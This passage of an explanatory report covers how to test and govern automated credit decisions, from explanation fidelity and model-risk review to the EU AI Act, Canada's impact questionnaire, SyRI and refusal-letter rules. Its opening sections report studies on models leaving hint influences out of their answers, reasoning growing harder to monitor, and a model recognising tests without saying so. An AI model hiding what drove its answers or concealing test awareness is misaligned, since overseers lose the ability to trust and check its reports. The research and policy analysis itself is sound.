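These percentages depend on how they are measured. A second way of judging the same cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which Young set out to extend, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit. A regulator who wanted to set a minimum rate would also have to specify the hints and the method of judging.

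Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young's conclusion that models suppress the information may be too strong, since answers to multiple-choice questions tend to be short, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) rightly distinguishes mentioning keywords from being faithful. Either way, the bank should log the reasoning text as well as the answer.

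When a hint is hard to decode, a model may have to work it out in writing, where a reader can see it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on eleven models with hints hidden in long multiplications, logic puzzles and similar tasks. Models that were not told to conceal anything tended to write out the decoding even when they didn't need to. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserted errors into the reasoning to see whether they carried through to the answer, also links the causal role of the text to the difficulty of the task. Sorting a bank payment is easy, so the bank has less reason to trust the model's written reasoning for that task.

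A better approach is to treat the written reason as a prediction and test it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds odd behaviour in a language model, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", with no other change, reduced the errors to one in 30 attempts. A full investigation costs one or two dollars.

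The bank could test the €9,000 payment the same way, by adding an earlier payment from the same client to the statement and running the model 30 times. If the model still labels the €9,000 payment "one-off" 28 times, the client's history was not the reason. The bank can then remove its own instruction to "treat irregular payments as one-off" and run the model again. If the label disappears, that instruction was the cause.

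### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also study a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. In principle, this could reveal an influence that the text doesn't mention.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether it does so in practice. They gave an AI predictor a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools that translate activations into words or labelled concepts. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, even when other companies' models made the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's output made the causal link between them explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

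The same kinds of tool had done well in earlier contests, where researchers trained a secret quirk into a model and asked auditors to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it is unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt. A method that passes a known-model test on an artificial case can therefore still fail on a real one.

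The negative result is limited because the predictors could only read activations, not alter them, and anyone could have answered the test questions by rerunning the model. Internal analysis should be most useful for questions that a rerun can't answer, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested but didn't mention it. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, one of the three tools revealed this in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. But nobody can check such findings independently, and developers' system cards tend to hedge them, as Karvonen and colleagues note.

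Anthropic has invested heavily in this research. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the company's team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months. The team aims, among other things, to monitor models by inspecting their activations directly, and it considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques for doing so. It also analyses models' internals to investigate incidents. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn to practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

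Testing explanations is urgent partly because models' written reasoning may be becoming harder to rely on for oversight. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than a predecessor's. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that developers must not make models more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinize. Britain's AI Security Institute cautions more generally, in its *Technical primer* (2026), that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work.

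For now, an auditor with access to a model's internals should treat what she finds there as a lead and confirm it by experiment wherever she can. A regulator should not accept internal analysis as the only proof of compliance. Internal analysis would add little for the loan network, which produces a single number and takes almost no computing time to rerun.

### Readable models, tested explanations or measured outcomes

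If explanations of complex models are this fragile, a regulator could forbid such models for serious decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and that developers should build models people can read. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a black box is ever necessary for such decisions. The argument is strong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it, and one that doesn't will mislead some applicants.

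The main objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Across the 24 datasets that Thackshanaramana used, logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time and XGBoost 82.7%, so logistic regression would make 350 more mistakes in 10,000 cases. The gap is probably smaller in lending, because the datasets ranged from physics to text, every model ran on default settings, and a skilled team could build a better readable model than plain logistic regression. But some loss of accuracy may remain, and it would mean rejecting some good borrowers whom a better model would have accepted.

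Evidence for tested explanations includes the 93.2% match in the credit simulation and experiments like the one with the renamed parameters, which give clear answers about models far too large to read. A points table can't interpret a bank statement, so of the two approaches, only testing is available for that task. But each test covers only one version of the model, one reference group and one set of inputs, so the bank has to repeat it after every update.

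A regulator could instead stop asking for reasons and measure results, as Colorado's Division of Insurance began to do. The best evidence for this approach comes from Thackshanaramana's comparison of XGBoost and logistic regression on a census dataset. When the two models made identical predictions about a person, sex was typically among the top three factors in the explanation for one model but not the other. An auditor looking for discrimination in the explanations would have suspected only one of the models, even though counting how each treated men and women would have given the same result for both.

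Outcome tests can also cover the whole process. If the supervisor compares refusal rates for freelancers and employees with similar earnings, the effect of the two-year rule will show up, although no explanation of the model would contain it. But good average results don't help an applicant whose income a clerk mistyped, because she needs a reason she can dispute.

Every regime should therefore include outcome tests, and the remaining choice is between readable models and tested explanations. For a credit score based on a few dozen numbers, Rudin's case for readable models seems stronger, and the vendor should have to justify using a network instead. Regulators could require the vendor, before it sells a network, to build the best points table it can and compare the two on the bank's own past loans. If the network accepts 300 more good borrowers in 10,000, the bank has a serious argument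 for using it with tested explanations. If it accepts only 20 more, applicants have little reason to put up with explanations that may change the next time the vendor retrains it.

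## Reviewing a system before it is used

Comparing a network with a points table is useful only if somebody can stop the launch because of the result. Stopping it gets harder once the bank has signed a five-year contract and trained its clerks, because few people there will then want to hear that the model refuses too many good freelancers. The review should therefore start before the purchase.

### Seven steps

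For the loan model, the bank's review could go like this (the details are invented).

1. *Inventory.* The bank enters the model in a list of all its systems, with the vendor, version, purpose and a named owner. It lists the two-year income rule too, because the rule changes scores.
2. *Classification.* The bank decides how much review the system needs. A model that can refuse thousands of people gets the full review, and a tool that sorts internal email gets a short one.
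3. *Impact assessment.* Staff write down whom the system may harm and how.
4. *Challenge.* People who neither built nor chose the model look for faults. They rerun the vendor's tests on the bank's own past loans and enter made-up applicants, including a freelancer with fourteen months of earnings.
5. *Decision.* A named person approves the system, refuses it or approves it with conditions, and signs the reasons.
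6. *Publication.* The bank publishes what the system does, whom it affects and what the review found.
7. *Review date.* The approval expires after twelve months, or earlier if the bank changes the version, the pass mark or a rule that feeds the model.

The last step would have helped the designer. The bank raised its pass mark from 55 to 60 without changing the model, so reviewing only new versions would have missed the change that led the bank to refuse her.

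### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have reviewed their models in roughly this way for years. In the United States they followed SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, until three federal regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge and applies it from a model's development through monitoring. Effective challenge requires authority as well as skill and independence, so an analyst who notices the 11-point gap for freelancers but cannot delay the launch does not meet the standard.

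The challengers' main task is *validation*, which normally takes place before first use. They begin by examining the model's design, assumptions and data. If the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the bank can use interpretability measures or compare the model with another one. The challengers also compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did, and repeat this while the model is in use. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should tell users about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use. The same principles apply to a purchased model, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

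The new guidance is a weak basis for an enforceable duty. The regulators state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, such as the language model that reads applicants' statements, and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, such as the two-year rule. It also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so a bank could follow the guidance fully and still count the wrongful refusal of a freelancer as only a small loss of interest income.

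At the same time, one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also announced that the regulators would ask for information on how banks use AI, including the kinds the regulators had just excluded.

### An internal audit for AI developers

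Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, several of them then at Google, proposed a review that extends further beyond the model. Their 2020 paper *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* borrows methods from aerospace, medicine and finance, and divides an internal audit into five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | What they might find at the loan vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Compare the intended use with the company's principles and think through possible harms | The vendor promises fair access to credit but has no policy on short work histories |
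| Mapping | List the people involved and affected, and interview staff | Clerks at client banks enter zero for some freelancers |
| Collecting artefacts | Gather datasheets, model cards and other records against a checklist | Nobody recorded how the banks that supplied training data counted freelance income |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rate each failure by likelihood and severity | The model scores 19% of good freelance borrowers below 60 |
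| Reflection | Weigh the results, plan repairs and advise on the launch | The vendor should not sell version 3.2 for freelancers yet |

The mapping stage is the most useful to the designer. An auditor who spends an hour with a clerk will probably learn about the two-year rule, which a statistician who tests only the model will never discover. The collecting stage is also useful because a missing document counts as a finding.

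Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and may share its blind spots, and they propose internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny. An internal team can see code and drafts that outsiders rarely get, and it can intervene before anyone is harmed. But the public may never learn of the team's advice if the company ignores it.

### Who should be able to refuse

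The head of lending should not have the final say on whether the bank uses the loan model, because she gains from every loan it speeds up. The vendor has an even larger interest in the launch. It would be better for the head of lending to propose the system and for the chief risk officer, who reports to the board, to approve or refuse it. Only the board should be able to overrule a refusal. It should give its reasons in writing, and the bank should send them to its supervisor.

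Under this arrangement, a risk officer may refuse too many systems, because he gets the blame for a bad launch and little credit for a good one. Conditional approval partly addresses this. For example, he could approve the model for salaried applicants and have experienced clerks assess freelancers until the gap falls below the vendor's own limit of five points.

A supervisor can check whether a risk officer's power to block a system is real by counting how often anyone uses it. If the officer has approved all forty systems sent to him in three years, without conditions or delays, his colleagues may be unusually careful, but the supervisor should also ask what happened to the last person who objected.

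### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government classifies automated decision systems with a scored questionnaire rather than leaving classification to each department's judgement. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete this questionnaire, called an algorithmic impact assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions that measure risk and 41 that measure *mitigation*, which is what the department has done to reduce that risk. The risk points add up to a raw score.

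Suppose a federal lending programme wanted to use the loan model and got these scores. The maximums are real and the last column is invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The loan model's raw score is 95 out of 169, or 56%, which puts it in Level III. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV anything higher. The table below gives the main differences between levels in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

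| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
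| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, repeated courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points can reduce a system's raw score by 15%. With 61 points, the loan programme falls just short and stays in Level III, but one more point would lower its score to 80.75, or 48%, and move the system to Level II. That point, perhaps earned through one more consultation, could let the programme use the model to refuse people without a human decision or the deputy head's approval. Any system with a raw score between 51% and about 59% can move down a level this way.

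A worse flaw in the instructions is that a team that does not know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option. This is strict for mitigation questions, since the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't describe, but for risk questions it rewards the team for not knowing. If 11 of the 95 points depended on facts about the training data that the vendor refused to disclose, the raw score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the system would again be placed in Level II. A regulator who copies the questionnaire should give unknown risks the highest score and set a minimum level for decisions such as refusing credit.

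Other parts are worth copying unchanged. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of design, when changes are still easy to make, and again before launch to confirm that the answers match the system it built. It publishes the final result and updates it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Publication lets outsiders see how little the lowest level requires. In one assessment published by the Government of Canada, the entries under training, business continuity and approval are all "None".

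The department still does its own scoring. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a consultation draft from November 2024, proposed that expert reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system, and that departments record complaints and cases where staff overrode the system. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the changes.

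The directive binds only federal institutions and exempts several oversight bodies, including the Auditor General. A private bank can use the questionnaire, which has an open licence, but nobody could penalise it for scoring itself too leniently or ignoring the result.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act binds private companies. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, the provider does this alone. Article 43, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, prescribes a procedure based on "internal control" that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", meaning an outside assessor authorised by an EU state.

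According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the loan vendor would have to verify three things: that its quality management system complies with the Act, that its technical documentation shows the model meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Because the vendor has nine employees, the person who signs may well have written the code.

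Outside assessment is mainly for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. Under Article 43, their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the European Commission's common specifications. Since most of those standards are still drafts, a provider today would need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

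AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, is assessed under the procedure for the product. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council made clear that adding AI does not in itself oblige a manufacturer to hire a notified body. Where product law already lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Omnibus also puts the AI Office in charge of outside assessments for certain systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or a company in the same group, developed. The AI Office must delegate these assessments to notified bodies, and the provider pays for them.

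Supporters of self-assessment point out that the provider knows its system best, and that few outside assessors yet have the skill to examine AI. Manufacturers of many ordinary products in the EU already declare conformity themselves. If every hiring and credit tool needed a notified body, small vendors would wait behind large ones and find the fees harder to afford.

The argument against letting vendors review their own systems is that they have a financial interest in the sale. The vendor decides whether its instructions are "sufficiently transparent", and nobody outside the company has to read the file until an authority asks for it, possibly after the model has refused loans to thousands of people. A doctor may notice when a medical device goes wrong, but a refused borrower sees only her own case, so she is less likely to notice that the model is faulty.

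The critics are right that vendors have an incentive to pass their own systems, but outside assessment would help less than they hope while the requirements stay this vague. A notified body would check the vendor's file against the same requirements, and the vendor would be paying it. For credit scoring, it seems better for authorities to examine a random sample of self-assessed files each year and publish how many fail. The Commission can extend outside assessment to further uses without a new law, and a high failure rate would be a good reason to do so.

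### The bank's own assessment under Article 27

Conformity assessment covers the vendor's product but not the bank's pass mark, two-year rule or appeals desk. Article 27 of the Act partly fills this gap by requiring some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first use. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from a Spanish consumer federation, lists the deployers covered: public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that, like the bank, use AI for credit scoring or insurance.

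The bank must describe the process in which it will use the model, for how long and how often, which groups the model may affect, the specific risks to those groups, and how humans will oversee it. It must also plan what to do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the supervising authority.

The bank could answer the question about groups with "loan applicants", but a more useful answer might be "about 3,000 freelancers a year with less than two full years of tax returns, whose income we enter as zero". After writing that, the bank would find it hard to leave that rule unchanged. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by ECNL, a civil-society legal centre, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that organisations will be tempted to reduce the exercise to a checklist.

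The official form could make this more likely. The AI Office has to develop a questionnaire, including an automated tool, to help deployers comply more easily. Under the Omnibus, a bank may also refer to, or paste in parts of, the data protection impact assessment that privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. In March 2026, the EU's privacy regulators adopted a common format for that assessment, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), and put it out for consultation. Reusing the assessment saves work and is reasonable for facts such as which data the bank holds. But a privacy team may never have asked whether the income rule treats freelancers fairly, and a cross-reference would hide that omission.

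Article 27 requires the bank to submit its assessment but does not require anyone to approve it, so the bank may start using the model without waiting for a reply. The exemption for systems already on the market before December 2027 covers deployers as well as providers, so if the bank keeps its current model, it may never have to write the assessment. The exemption is more limited for public authorities, because systems meant for them must comply by August 2030, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

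### Public registers

Publishing the outcome lets people outside the review question it. The Act creates an EU database where providers must register most listed high-risk systems. Public authorities must also register their own use of such systems, with a summary of the Article 27 assessment. A private bank doesn't have to register its use, so the designer could look up the vendor's model in the database but couldn't find out there that her bank uses it.

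Providers must also register a system that falls within a listed use but that they have concluded is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. (The loan vendor cannot use this exception, since its model profiles people.) The Omnibus shortened these entries, so a provider no longer has to publish a short summary of its reasons, though it must still document them and show them to an authority on request. The change saves the provider perhaps one paragraph of writing, but it removes the part of the entry most useful to a journalist checking the provider's conclusion.

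Three governments have more experience with registers.

| Register | Legal force | Entries | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Compulsory for central government as a matter of policy, not statute | 33 in January 2025 | Slow publication; exemptions such as national security |
| Dutch algorithm register | No general statutory duty | Several hundred by the end of 2024 | Most government AI systems missing in a 2024 audit |
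| New York City's annual list of agency tools | Local law | A record number in March 2026, according to the city | No complete inventory; agencies report their own tools |

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported the UK figure about a year after the government made the records compulsory for ministries. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations and counted 433 AI systems. The register had several hundred entries, but only 5% of these systems were in it, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them.

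New York City has the firmest legal duty of the three but has had similar problems. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports on a follow-up by the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, whose 2023 audit had found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" at agencies including the police and the education department. By April 2026 the city had only partially carried out his recommendations. It had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks, but it had no complete inventory, no consistent citywide standards and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. The comptroller also objected that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools and that some risk assessments were voluntary.

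The city replied that its March report had documented more tools than ever before. The comptroller's criticism can still be right, because a longer list can leave out tools an agency would rather not discuss. The City Council has passed laws creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but by late summer the city had announced little beyond a budget for six positions.

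A legal duty to register evidently isn't enough if nobody looks for missing entries. The new office could compare the register with the contracts and software payments that agencies already have to record, and ask about every AI vendor missing from the register. Staff who know about an unregistered tool would also need a safe way to report it.

### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court ended the use of SyRI (System Risk Indication) largely because nobody outside the government could check it. The system combined records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing, and flagged people who might be committing fraud. Its legal basis dated from 2014, and authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil-society groups and two well-known writers brought the case against the state.

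The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also told the court that SyRI was a fairly simple comparison of files and did not learn by itself. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague found that it could not verify this because the state had not shown it the model. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI did not strike the fair balance that the European Convention on Human Rights requires between that aim and respect for private life. They also found the use of SyRI insufficiently transparent and verifiable. They ruled that the relevant provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

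The court found a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because of their income or migration background, and no way to establish whether the state had dealt with that risk. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The lack of information counted against the state, which had chosen to keep the system secret. The amount of personal data involved also weighed against the law, so the judgment does not make every secret model unlawful.

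The judges also criticised the fact that no independent body had to examine whether each SyRI project was necessary and proportionate before the minister approved it. Officials had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so someone wrongly suspected of fraud might never know there was anything to contest.

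## Explaining a decision to the person affected

Unlike the people SyRI flagged, a refused borrower at least knows there is a decision to contest, but without the reason she can't tell whether to correct a mistake or pay off a debt. US lenders have had to give such reasons for about fifty years, so the US rules are the best example of a working duty to explain.

### Refusal notices in the United States

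Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over that regulation from the Federal Reserve in July 2011 (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)*, 2011). The bureau enforces it against the largest banks and many other lenders, and other federal agencies cover the rest. Applicants can also sue.

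The lender must name the specific factors that counted most in its decision. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score or that the refusal followed the lender's internal policies. According to the CFPB's official interpretation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If one factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that factor.

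The standard doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason. The borrower with 24 years of credit history in the earlier simulation would have learned nothing useful from a reason in that form.

Two CFPB circulars applied these rules to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when they use complex algorithms, so they can't lawfully use a model that prevents them from identifying those reasons. The second circular (CFPB, 2023) dealt with the checklist of reasons on the bureau's own sample forms, which many lenders copy. A lender can't just tick the nearest box if it doesn't describe the real reason. For example, a lender whose model marks an applicant down because of her profession probably breaks the law if it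 tells her that her income was insufficient, even if the lender regards profession as a guide to future income.

The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list, and a lender should check that list before relying on the 2023 circular. The duty to give specific reasons still applies to a lender with an unreadable model, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. Enforcement has changed more. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* counts nearly 70 revoked guidance documents and reports that the bureau has dropped most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. For now, a US applicant who receives a vague letter may have to rely on her own lawyer.

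### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In most of these cases the person can ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Article 15 lets her request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

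In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* puts it. A bank had refused a German applicant after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. In such cases, the word "solely" in the rule on automated decisions had seemed to let both companies avoid explaining the decision. The agency could say that it only calculated a number and the bank decided, while the bank could say that it had never seen the agency's method.

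The judgment matters to the designer because a clerk confirmed her refusal two minutes after the model produced it. If the bank's clerks almost always follow the score, Article 22 probably still applies to her case despite the clerk's confirmation. If the vendor calculates the scores on its own servers, it may owe her an explanation too.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

SCHUFA left open how much an applicant can find out. In the next case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her insufficiently creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or even to explain adequately why it couldn't. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, another court asked the Court of Justice of the EU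 what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the judges answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard. The information is meant to help her check her data and contest the decision, and a list of several million model weights would not help her do either. The judges suggested that a company could instead give her a counterfactual, which explains how far different data would have changed the result.

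The words "actually applied" also rule out reasons that could support the decision but played no part in it. A regulator can therefore demand the fidelity tests described earlier, even though the GDPR doesn't mention them.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that an Austrian provision generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an *in camera* (closed-door) procedure.

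This is a good solution for a lender with a real secret, because the authority can examine the weights without publishing them. It also means that a lender can't just tell an applicant that its method is confidential. But the authority needs staff who can judge which details would expose the secret, and the applicant has to wait while they decide.

### Changes proposed in 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a second simplification package, separate from the AI Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the new text would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into something more permissive. By March 2026 the member states' first compromise draft appeared to have dropped this structural change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

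The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Until those talks produce a law, Articles 15 and 22 apply as they stand.

The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive also gives borrowers a more specific right. From 20 November 2026, it requires national laws to let applicants get a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, give their view and ask for a review. The right isn't limited to assessments that are solely automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee take part.

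### Article 86 and Colorado's law

The AI Act contains a similar right that also applies outside credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, including those where a human reached her own conclusion. "Main elements" should also cover the two-year income rule. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

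The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. Within those uses, it applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. National or EU law can restrict it. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, interprets this to mean that the GDPR takes precedence.

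Even the start date of Article 86 is open to argument. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones the core high-risk rules to December 2027 but leaves Article 86 at the general date of 2 August 2026. A bank could argue that the postponed rules include the one that classifies systems as high-risk, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any system. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which was not postponed. The exemption for systems already on the market may also cover the bank's current model. Until a court settles these points, the designer would do better to rely on the GDPR and the credit directive.

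Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which would have regulated high-risk systems in general, with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) reports that companies must explain an adverse outcome within 30 days and face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* adds that people can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, obtain human review, but that many of the industries likely to use such tools are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

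The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it at first. xAI has challenged it in court and has 28 days to request an injunction once the state finishes writing its detailed rules. LawFuel reported in June that a stay bars the state from enforcing the law until 14 days after the judge rules on that request.

### Two refusal letters

Here is a letter that the bank might send the designer now.

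> We are sorry to tell you that your application did not reach the score our lending policy requires. The main reasons were that your recorded income is too low for this loan and your credit-card balance is more than half the card's limit. Our scoring method is confidential. If you disagree with this decision, you may write to our appeals desk.

The letter's seemingly specific second sentence mentions "recorded income" but leaves out that the bank recorded zero for someone who earns €41,000. Because of the letter, she could spend six months paying down her card, and the bank would then refuse her again. An American regulator could object to the letter on the same grounds as in the profession example, and a European one could object that it omits the procedure the bank actually applied.

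This version does better.

> We have refused your loan application because a computer model scored it 57 out of 100, and we lend only at 60 or above. You told us that you earn €41,000 a year from freelance work. We counted this as zero because we ignore freelance income until we have two full years of tax returns, and you have been freelance for fourteen months. If we had counted it, and nothing else had changed, you would have scored 71 and we would have made the loan. Your card balance, at 62% of your limit, also lowered your score, but paying it off would not have been enough. A clerk confirmed the refusal without changing anything. You can ask for a new decision from a senior lending officer who was not involved and who can set the two-year rule aside. She will need your invoices and bank statements, and will answer with reasons within fifteen working days.

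The sentence beginning "We counted this as zero" is the most important because it gives the fact that decided the case and the rule behind it, so she knows what to dispute. The next sentence is a counterfactual, so an auditor can check it by rerunning the decision with the changed facts.

The bank can't honestly send the second letter yet. Its appeals desk still can't question policy, so no officer has the power promised in the letter's last paragraph.

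### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only the score and the model's reasons will tend to confirm them, because she sees nothing that contradicts them. She needs the original application and documents, the values the model received, the rules that altered them, and whatever the applicant has sent since. The most useful display would be one line comparing the value the applicant declared with the value the model used, such as "declared €41,000, used €0". Officials in the Dutch benefits scandal reportedly had no access to the algorithm's inputs, so they could not have made this comparison.

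The reviewer also needs the power to change the outcome. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on automated decisions that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Formal power isn't enough if a manager asks for a written defence of every reversal but not of confirmations. The bank should ask for equally short reasons for both.

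Time is the easiest of these to provide. If the bank spends fifteen minutes reviewing each of 2,000 contested refusals a year, it needs 500 hours of staff time, about a third of one full-time job.

### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

Lawmakers often assume that a reviewer who sees the model's reasons will notice when they are wrong. The experiments mostly contradict this.

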